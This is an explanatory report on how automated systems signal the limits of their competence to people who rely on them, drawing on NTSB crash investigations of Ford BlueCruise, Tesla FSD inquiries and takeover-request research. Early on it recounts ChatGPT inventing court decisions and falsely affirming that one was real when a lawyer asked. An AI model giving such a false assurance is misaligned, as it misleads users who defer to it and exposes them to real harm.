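# How AI systems should signal the limits of their competence to people who defer to them

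## What is a limit signal, and when can it help someone who defers?

Many people act on the output of automated systems without checking it, as when a driver lets a car steer or a lawyer lets a chatbot look up precedents. These systems handle some kinds of cases well and others badly, and the person relying on them often cannot tell which kind they are facing. Researchers in human factors and, more recently, in machine learning have therefore studied how a system could use words, displays or actions to warn its user in time.

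Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras to monitor the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, that happened while the software was engaged and visibility was reduced by conditions such as glare or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either did not detect the reduced visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact.

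The chatbot example is from New York, where a federal judge in 2023 fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had said yes.

Glare and case citations were *competence limits* of these systems, meaning situations or tasks in which a system is likely to fail or to do worse than its user expects. A *limit signal* is anything a system says, shows or does from which the user can learn that the system is near such a limit or has reached it. Examples include a chime, a hedged sentence, a refusal to answer and a car slowing down. *Deference* means following a system's output without an independent check, which can be sensible. Someone who knows little tax law may do best by following software that is right nine times in ten, but that person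 has no way to recognise the cases it gets wrong.

### Known, detected and undetected limits

The maker knows some limits before anyone uses the system. Ford's engineers designed one model's cruise control not to brake above 65 mph for vehicles its sensors have never registered as moving, and the owner's manual does not state this limit, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. A maker can signal a known limit in a manual, in training or in a standing on-screen notice, or can build the system so that it will not switch on where the limit applies. None of these methods requires the system to monitor its own performance while it runs, but a manual or notice requires the user to remember the limit and recognise when it applies.

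Other limits show up only during use, through measurements that track difficulty. A car may detect a blocked camera or a disappearing lane marking, and a language model may assign a low probability to its own answer. Detecting the limit makes a timely signal possible. The car can sound an alert, and the chatbot can state how likely it is to be right (*verbalized uncertainty*) or decline to answer (*abstention*). The signal may still come too late, because the driver can use only the time left after the system's delays. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July while the investigation was still open, NHTSA asked how long the system took to recognise an obstruction after it came into view, to alert the driver after detecting it, and to disengage after the alert.

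A system that doesn't detect that it has reached a limit can't warn the user in that case. This is a *silent failure*, in which the output looks the same as usual. The maker can still publish how often such failures occur or build a better detector. Tesla built a better detector, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The July letter includes a request based on similar distinctions, for Tesla to list the conditions in which FSD recognises reduced visibility and continues driving, the conditions in which it recognises reduced visibility and hands over to the driver, and the conditions in which it can't recognise reduced visibility.

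Users who have learned that a system warns of trouble will also take the absence of a warning as an all-clear, which is a mistake when the detector cannot catch the problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, describes this difficulty. People cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, so they need alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault from the operator by correcting for it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which an AI system does not do when it invents a citation in the format of a real one.

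SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation that specify who must detect problems. At Level 2, which includes FSD and Ford's system, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road at all times. The driver is formally responsible for catching hazards and failures of the automation, including failures that trigger no alert. At Level 3, the driver may look away, but the car may request that the driver resume control. This alert is called a *takeover request*, and the time between it and the moment the system can no longer cope is the *time budget*. A Level 3 driver who is reading has little else to alert them to a problem. A chatbot with a small-print instruction to check its answers formally puts its users in the position of the Level 2 driver, whether or not they actually check.

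### Following and rejecting

A system's output is right or wrong, and the user follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | User follows the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI. About ten of them used this definition of reliance, and most of the others also considered what the user would have answered alone.

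Reliance is a behavior, whereas Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust and reliance don't always match. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, and Raees and Papangelis note that users can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. A signal that lowers people's trust ratings helps them only if it also changes which outputs they follow.

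However, the table sorts decisions by an outcome the user could not see. A person who sensibly follows answers that each have a 90% chance of being right will still land in the overreliance cell one time in ten. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They add that the table treats a near tie between the human's chances and the system's the same as a case in which one was far better than the other, though the wrong choice matters much only in the second case. The table is still useful for naming errors, but judging whether a person used a signal well requires knowing how likely the person and the system each were to be right.

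### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be good in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence a system states matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it marks every answer "80% sure", it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the number doesn't help the user find the 20 errors. Now suppose it marks each right answer 99% and each wrong one 95%. Discrimination is perfect, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but calibration is very poor, because none of the answers marked 95% are right. A user who takes the figures at face value will follow all 100 answers, while a user who has noticed the pattern can reject exactly the 20 wrong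 ones.

To decide whether to rely on a particular answer, a user needs a confidence figure that discriminates, meaning that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the figure is also calibrated, the user can take it at face value without first learning the system's habits. Calibration is easier to repair, because a developer with test results can relabel answers labelled 95% with their measured accuracy, whereas relabelling can't make a figure that never varies distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

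Calibration and discrimination also have other uses in the literature. Lee and See use *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and *resolution* for how closely that trust follows differences in capability. Guo and colleagues measure a "discrimination loss", the payoff people forgo because they fail to distinguish cases where the AI's judgment is better from cases where their own is. These terms describe the user, who may fail to tell such cases apart even when the signal discriminates very well.

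### When a signal changes the best choice

Guo and colleagues describe an ideal decision-maker who has two recommendations, her own and the system's, and in each case takes the one with the higher expected payoff. They compare her with a person who must always take one or always take the other. If every right answer is worth the same, expected payoff is the chance of being right. This implies that a signal helps someone who already defers only if, given the signal, the system is less likely to be right than the person's best alternative.

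A system might answer 80% of questions correctly and flag a fifth of its answers as doubtful, with 90% of the unflagged answers and 40% of the flagged ones correct (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%). A user who ignores the flags and accepts every answer will be right 80% of the time. A user who heeds them accepts the unflagged answers and looks elsewhere for the rest, so their overall accuracy depends on how often the alternative is right on the flagged questions.

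| Alternative on flagged answers | Ignores the flag | Heeds the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, right 60% of the time | 80% | 84% |
| Own judgement, right 30% of the time | 80% | 78% |
| A source the signal names, right 95% of the time | 80% | 91% |

The gain in accuracy from heeding the flag is the share of answers flagged multiplied by the difference between the alternative's accuracy and the system's on those answers. For the first user that is 0.2 × (60% − 40%), or 4 percentage points. For the second user the difference is negative, so she does best to keep following the system on flagged answers and gains nothing from the flag.

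The same numbers support the complaint about the two-by-two table. Out of 100 answers, a user who heeds the flag follows 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and sets aside 8 right ones and 12 wrong ones to work out those cases alone. The counts are the same for the user who ends at 84% and the user who ends at 78%. Heeding the flag also raises underreliance from 0 cases to 8 for both users, even though it plainly leaves the first user better off.

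Good discrimination is therefore not enough by itself. If the system had been right on 70% of its flagged answers, the flag would still have marked the weaker ones, but a user with 60% accuracy should have ignored it. The comparison must also use the alternative's accuracy on the flagged questions, because questions that are hard for the system may be hard for the user too, and a person who does well on average may do badly on them. Checking also takes time and effort. It raises the first user's chance of being right by 20 percentage points on each flagged answer, so she should skip it when the time and effort outweigh a fifth of the value of a right answer to her.

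All this assumes that the user knows the probabilities. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that access to AI cannot worsen the decisions of someone who knows them and acts on them optimally, and that it adds less the more expert the person is. Flags, by contrast, seem to help people more the better they are on the flagged cases, at least if they keep following the unflagged answers. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a decision-maker who is unsure how good the AI's predictions are, and finds that it is much harder to construct a rule that makes real use of them and still guarantees a better result than ignoring the AI. "This answer may be wrong" leaves a reader in a similar position. The user with 60% accuracy should look elsewhere if the warning means that the answer has a 40% chance of being right, but not if it means 75%.

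### Somewhere to turn

People tend to defer where they cannot judge for themselves, so they are likely to be closer to the user with 30% accuracy than the one with 60%, and a warning alone helps them least. They also need a better source to turn to. In the example, a signal that names a good source raises either user's accuracy by 11 points. Abstaining without naming one can do harm, because the user can no longer fall back on the system's doubtful answers. The 30% user's accuracy then falls from 80% to 78%. Abstaining can still make sense when she can safely leave the question open, or when a wrong answer is much worse than none.

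In a car, the alternative to the automated system is usually the driver, who becomes less able to take over after deferring to it for a long time. Bainbridge described how this happens to plant operators. Their manual skills decay without use, and they lack a current picture of the plant's state when they haven't been controlling it. She reported that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get that picture. Yet operators of automated plants are likely to have to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual. She thought manual shutdown was workable if the process could wait several minutes, but that failures developing within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. *The ironies of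 automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that the ironies she described persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

People may also misjudge how well they would do without the system. Lee and See report that operators lean towards manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust in the system is low, and towards the automation when their self-confidence is low. This is roughly the comparison the rule asks for, but it is based on how operators feel. In an experiment they cite by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. An accurate figure for the system's performance can still lead to a poor choice if the user misjudges her own.

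### Misuse, disuse and trust

Concern about both kinds of error predates language models. In their 1997 article *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field the terms *misuse*, for overreliance on automation, and *disuse*, for neglecting or underusing it. Their account of disuse matters for any system that warns, because they argued that disuse commonly results from false alarms. These often arise because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is.

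Lee and See adopted both terms and described trust as the link between what people believe about a system and what they do with it. They gave examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, whereas some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Their first recommendation to designers was therefore to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They also advised showing how a system's past performance depends on the situation, which amounts to a limit signal given in advance. Finally, they suggested that simpler automation might sometimes be the better choice, even if it is less capable, because its operators could understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

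## What do crash investigations show about limits that were not signalled?

In early 2024, two drivers using Ford's BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles at highway speed in separate crashes eight days apart, and three people died. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, provided they keep watching the road. The NTSB investigated both crashes and published a joint report in March 2026. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with a camera facing the driver, and enough data survived that investigators could reconstruct much of what each car detected and signalled in the seconds before impact.

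### What the car would not brake for

Three functions might have reacted to a stopped vehicle. Adaptive cruise control, which BlueCruise combines with automatic lane centring, slows the car behind other traffic. Forward collision warning shows a visual alert and sounds a chime. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the driver does not respond to a hazard or does not brake hard enough.

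The 65 mph rule for vehicles never registered as moving was part of the cruise control, and Ford told the NTSB that it chose the rule because of false alarms. Sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and these mistakes are more likely at the long range needed to detect obstacles at high speed. Braking suddenly for an overpass also affects surrounding traffic. Ford said it weighed these risks in a way consistent with the rest of the industry.

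Emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it needed strong evidence. The system gave each detected object a confidence score from 0 to 5, from camera and radar data combined, and braked only at 5. Ford's representatives told investigators they would not expect the current generation of systems to reach 5 for a stopped vehicle at night and at high speed. The collision warning needed less evidence because a needless chime does less harm than needless hard braking.

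The manual explained little of this. It said that emergency braking and collision warning worked for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, but might have trouble at night with vehicles that had no tail lights. The NTSB called this information "somewhat conflicting". The manual also warned that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it left out the 65 mph rule. Experience could mislead owners too, because someone who had often felt the car slow behind traffic had no reason to suspect that it treated a stopped car differently at 70 mph.

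Safety ratings didn't reveal the problem either. The Mach-E had done well in tests with a stopped vehicle, but the US government tested the warning only up to 45 mph and the braking only up to 25 mph, and the European tests only went up to about 50 mph.

### San Antonio

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a man was driving a Ford on Interstate 10 in Texas with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The NTSB could not establish why, though the Honda's driver had nearly four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, who was controlling her speed manually, changed lanes and avoided the Honda. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered away, and the Ford hit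 the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

The Ford driver had been following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. His car's *driver monitoring system*, the sensors and alerts that check whether a driver is attending to the road, used a camera on the steering column to track his gaze. It worked in steps:

1. After 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road, the driver gets a first alert. It combines a chime with a message on the instrument panel, unless the driver is already looking at that panel, in which case it is only visual.
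2. If the first alert was only visual and the driver does not look up, the chime follows 3 seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts become more urgent, with a continuous sound and a vibration or other alert the driver can feel.
4. Finally the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot see the lane lines.

A look at the road of as little as 0.2 seconds resets the 5-second timer.

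The driver got alerts with a chime 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Each meant that he had been looking away for at least 5 seconds and possibly 8. In the last 5 seconds he alternated three times between the screen and the road, looking at the screen for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds at a time and at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds at a time, or 1 second in total. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further distraction alert. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

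The rating followed from the rule because the timer measured only the longest unbroken look away from the road, and his looks at the screen were all well short of 5 seconds. They were also shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for in-car devices. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2, and repeat indefinitely without an alert, spending 96% of the time with his eyes off the road. At 75 mph, the car would travel 550 feet in each cycle.

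Such short glances at the road do little to help a driver spot a stopped car. At night, on a nearly empty road, a driver can tell that a vehicle ahead is stopped mainly by seeing its image grow, which takes time to notice. Hazards are also easier to miss when people don't expect them. In a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe that the NTSB cites, people who saw brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he did not recall any alerts from the car.

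The data can't confirm that the car gave no collision warning, because the module that would have recorded one saved nothing from this crash. Other recorders show that the car never requested emergency braking.

### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford on Interstate 95 using BlueCruise, its hands-free driving system. She was travelling at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford then struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius, who were outside or getting out of their cars, both died.

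This time the module saved its data for the final 2 seconds, which show how late the car detected the Elantra.

| Time before impact | What the car registered |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle, probably the Genesis leaving the lane |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, at confidence level 0 |
| Last 0.2 seconds | A request for a collision warning |

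The forward camera never identified a threat, so the NTSB concluded that the late detection probably came from the radar alone. The module records requests for a warning but not whether the warning went off. Any warning would have come too late for the driver to do anything.

The driver had received one distraction alert, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last 5 seconds, the monitoring system recorded that she was looking at the road and rated her attentive, with high confidence. But a picture the driver-facing camera took 2 seconds before the impact shows her left hand at the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone.

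The NTSB tested whether the system could have mistaken a glance at a phone for a glance at the road. Investigators seated a volunteer in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the one in the picture, and checked how the system classified his gaze as he looked at several points. When he looked at a phone held in front of him, upright or sideways, the system classified him as looking at the windshield. Without the phone, it correctly classified a look at the top of the steering wheel as a look at the instruments. The camera points up at the driver's face and cannot see a phone held between the wheel and the windshield, which lies in the same direction as the road.

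The test involved one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often. It also doesn't prove that the driver was using her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and the investigators never got access to the phone itself. She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Alcohol alone could explain why she failed to react.

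### What the alerts were about

Each driver had received at least one alert in the half minute before the crash, but these alerts were reminders to look at the road. None gave any information about the car's limits, such as that it would not slow for a stopped vehicle at that speed. The only possible signal of a limit in either record is the collision warning that the Philadelphia car requested in the last fifth of a second before the crash.

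An attention alert can still help with a limit the system cannot detect, because a watching driver may notice what the sensors miss. But it gives the driver no reason to be more careful in one place than another. It also helps only if the driver acts on what they see, and Victor and colleagues found that drivers with their eyes on a hazard could still wrongly expect the car to deal with it.

The two crashes involved two kinds of limit that call for different signals. The first was the 65 mph rule, which Ford knew about and which depended on the car's speed. The car could have shown a message on the instrument panel whenever it exceeded 65 mph without needing a new sensor, although the message would have stayed on for most of a highway trip and drivers might have stopped noticing it. The second was the failure to detect a stopped vehicle. In Philadelphia, the car had no sign of the stopped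 Elantra until 0.4 seconds before the impact, so it could not have warned the driver any earlier. Removing the 65 mph rule would not have saved anyone there, because 0.4 seconds left almost no time to brake. In San Antonio, the missing data make it impossible to tell whether the sensors picked up the Honda and the rule suppressed the response, or the sensors never picked it up.

It is unclear whether the drivers would have behaved differently if they had known about the rule. The NTSB wrote that lack of familiarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. For San Antonio, it noted that the driver had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and had shown knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. This is good evidence that he knew he was supposed to watch the road, but weak evidence that he knew about a rule the manual did not contain. For Philadelphia, the same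 report states that investigators found nothing to establish how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise, which is hard to reconcile with ruling out unfamiliarity as a factor.

Still, both drivers were already ignoring an instruction that BlueCruise repeats through its alerts, so another sentence in the manual would probably have changed little. A message on the panel might have helped more, particularly in San Antonio, where the driver was sober and kept looking up. The crashes don't show whether it would have, because neither driver saw such a message.

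Drivers may also take the absence of an alert as permission to do other things. Jennifer Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, her statement as chair of the NTSB, described a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT in which drivers learned the sequence of alerts and used the gaps in it to do other things. The Philadelphia driver may have done something similar. The NTSB thought she had probably positioned her phone to avoid alerts, although this rests on a single picture. In both cars, drivers could learn from experience exactly what they could do without triggering an alert, but the alerts were unrelated to where the car was likely to fail.

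Some systems make their imperfection noticeable by the way they drive. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on steering assistance that yields more easily to the driver's hands and holds the middle of the lane less precisely. Drivers can feel the car wander a little, and they stay more engaged. This resembles Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously, except that the car shows a small weakness continuously instead of a large one at the end. The approach helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel, and both Ford drivers were using a hands-free mode. Drivers also learn only that the steering is imperfect, and would have to infer that the braking might be too.

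### Earlier Level 2 crashes

The first fatal US crash involving partial automation happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, and the NTSB investigated three more Level 2 crashes before the Ford cases. All four involved Teslas, which measured the driver's force on the steering wheel to infer whether the driver was engaged, while the Fords, in hands-free mode, used the camera.

| Crash | What the car failed to avoid | What the car monitored | What the driver did |
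|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | A tractor-trailer | Force on the wheel | Applied detectable force for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of automated driving |
| Culver City, January 2018 | A stationary fire truck | Force on the wheel | Did not react to an obvious hazard |
| Mountain View, March 2018 | A crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier) | Force on the wheel | Played a game on his phone |
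| Delray Beach, 2019 | A tractor-trailer | Force on the wheel | Did not react to an obvious hazard |
| San Antonio, 2024 | A stationary car | Gaze | Alternated between the navigation screen and the road |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Two stationary cars | Gaze | Faced forward, probably looking at a phone |

Homendy said that overreliance on automation had played a role in all four earlier crashes, and the NTSB reached the same conclusion about the two Ford crashes. Investigators usually inferred overreliance from the driver's behaviour. If an attentive driver would have had time to react and this driver didn't, they concluded that the driver had disengaged. That is reasonable when a car drives straight into a fire truck, but it doesn't show what the driver believed about the system. The evidence would look the same whether the driver thought the car would stop for anything or knew it might not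 but was bored.

Driver monitoring improved between the first case and the last. Force on the wheel does not show where a driver is looking, and after Williston the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better measure. Ford was not one of them because it made no Level 2 cars at the time, but its camera is the kind of improvement the agency wanted. The NTSB also praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways, which the car enforces so that drivers do not have to remember the rule. However, a better measure of where the driver is looking does not help the car detect its own limits.

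### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction. The distraction was likely from the navigation system and stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors were the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the place where the Honda had stopped. The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and on her distraction, which was likely due to a phone and stemmed from overreliance and misuse. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed management feature properly with BlueCruise. The feature reads speed limits and adjusts the cruise speed, but drivers could leave it off or set it to allow 20 mph above the limit.

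The NTSB sent out six new recommendations in April 2026 and asked for replies within 90 days:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems that address their known limitations, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short looks away from the road, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short.
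- NHTSA should require Level 2 cars to notify their maker of serious crashes.
- NHTSA should require Level 2 cars to record data on the automation, including the alerts given to the driver.
- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles.
- Ford should also require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers can currently switch it off, and should set tighter limits on speeding.

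None of the six recommendations is for Ford to put the 65 mph rule in the manual or display it while the car is moving. The NTSB thinks instructions and warnings against inattention have limited effect and prefers designs that keep drivers engaged. It also considers it ineffective to expect drivers to understand the limits of emergency braking and choose a safe speed. Under its proposal for maximum speeds, the car would enforce a limit that drivers currently have to know about. At the time of the crashes, BlueCruise allowed up to 80 mph in hands-free mode and 113 mph with hands on the wheel.

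Carmakers can also raise the limit itself. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated how such braking might have changed the San Antonio crash. If the Ford had started braking hard 146 feet from the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. By one estimate, this would have cut the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. A warning at the same distance would have left the driver 1.3 seconds to look up, understand and brake.

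The European New Car Assessment Programme already applies a stricter monitoring rule for its top safety ratings. A car must issue an alert after the driver looks away for 3 seconds, and must detect when short looks away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds would have exceeded the 10-second total, unless he had looked at the road for 2 full seconds in between.

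In the US, NHTSA told the investigators in July 2025 that it was continuing its research on driver monitoring and had the expertise to develop performance standards by itself. That year it also dropped a planned rule on recording data from partial automation. Ford's representatives said during the investigation that its braking performance reflected the limits of the industry's sensors and a deliberate balance against false alarms. That is a serious argument, because false alarms often lead people to abandon a system, as Parasuraman and Riley described. Although it justifies the decision not to brake, it does not explain why the manual left that decision out.

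### What crash reports leave out

Investigators study crashes, so they never see the drivers who looked up in time. The two Ford drivers received alerts and crashed anyway, but an unknown number of other drivers received the same alerts, looked back at the road and avoided a crash. These cases therefore can't show that the alerts are ineffective. They also lack a comparison group. The woman who avoided the Honda was driving without automation, but she differed from the Ford driver in other ways too, most obviously by watching the road. The Genesis driver in Philadelphia avoided the stopped cars but hit the barriers.

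The record of crashes is also incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Carmakers must report serious Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, and between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla reported 2,439 incidents and Ford 35. Much of that gap is probably due to differences in how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmitted, whereas Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. The counts are therefore weak evidence of which system is safer.

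A crash report can establish how a particular failure can happen, but not how often it does. The San Antonio data prove, without a comparison group, that a driver could spend four of his last five seconds looking at a screen and still count as attentive. The phone test likewise needed only one volunteer to expose a gap in the monitoring.

The best evidence on crash rates that the NTSB cites is a 2024 study by Cicchino at the IIHS. It compared 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs that had Level 2 systems to the same or similar vehicles that had only crash avoidance features, such as collision warning and emergency braking. After controlling for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, the study did not find a lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2 systems. The institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. By contrast, Homendy cites an earlier IIHS study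 in which cars with both collision warning and emergency braking had 50% fewer rear-end crashes.

The finding weakens the claim that partial automation makes driving safer, but it doesn't show that automation makes driving more dangerous. The study covered older systems than BlueCruise. It also compared cars by their equipment, so it cannot show what happened while the automation was on, let alone whether better signals of its limits would have prevented crashes. A system might prevent some crashes by keeping the car in its lane and cause others by encouraging drivers to look away, and the two effects could cancel out in the total number of crashes.

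## How well do people respond when a car asks them to take over?

Unlike the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia, a Level 3 car is supposed to warn its driver before the automation reaches a limit. Researchers have tested takeover requests in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators. They have mostly measured how fast drivers respond, and less often how well they drive afterward.

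### From the request to the first deliberate input

A takeover runs roughly like this:

1. The car detects a limit ahead, such as a blocked lane or missing lane markings.
2. It issues the request, usually a tone and an icon, and keeps driving for the time being.
3. The driver looks up and puts down whatever they were holding.
4. The driver's hands return to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
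5. The driver works out what is wrong and where the other vehicles are.
6. The driver steers or brakes deliberately for the first time.

The driver's steps overlap, and researchers disagree about which one ends the takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two conventions. Some experimenters stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point. They cite work by Zeeb and colleagues and by Yoon and Ji in which the time drivers needed to get into position hardly varied between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

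A driver's physical readiness is a poor guide to whether they know what to do. Gold and Bengler (2014) found that drivers looked at the road within 0.7 to 0.9 seconds of a request to take over and touched the wheel within 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. Even a driver's first conscious input proves little about whether they understand the situation, since they can swerve into the next lane without checking that it is empty.

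### An experiment with five and seven seconds of warning

Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), looked at how drivers manoeuvred as well as how quickly they reacted. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The participants did a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. To make sure they stopped watching the road, the researchers told them that the automation was flawless and would ask for help if it needed any.

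After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, the car sounded a tone and showed an icon. Half the drivers were then 5 seconds from the crash, and half were 7 seconds away. The middle lane was free, so they could brake or steer around the crash. A comparison group drove the same route manually, with no warning sound.

| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
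|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| Mean time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Mean peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

With either time budget, drivers taking over from automation reached two to three times the peak acceleration of manual drivers. This measure combines braking and steering forces, so a higher figure means a more violent manoeuvre, with the tyres closer to losing grip. Three drivers in the 5-second group made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, which could have caused a collision if a car had been in their blind spot.

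The drivers who had 7 seconds to take over from automation first steered or braked with about 4 seconds left. Manual drivers with 5 seconds reacted sooner, so they had only slightly less time left, and they changed lanes far more gently. Gold and colleagues concluded that two extra seconds did not fully make up for having lost track of the road. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty on a longer timescale, and dealt with it by coming to the control room early.

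The groups were small, and the comparison of drivers using automation who had 7 seconds with manual drivers who had 5 seconds included only five manual drivers. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that taking over from automation makes an emergency manoeuvre worse, but weaker evidence that 7 seconds of warning produces a gentler manoeuvre than 5.

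### What speeds drivers up and slows them down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is a poor measure of how fast they could have taken over.

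Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which comes closest to showing cause and effect.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
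| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s |

The last three rows rest on five or fewer studies each.

Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on manual driving between how fast people can react and how fast they see a reason to. A driver who isn't in a hurry checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. A short takeover time can be a bad sign because it often goes with an emergency and harsh braking. Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to treat it as a goal in itself.

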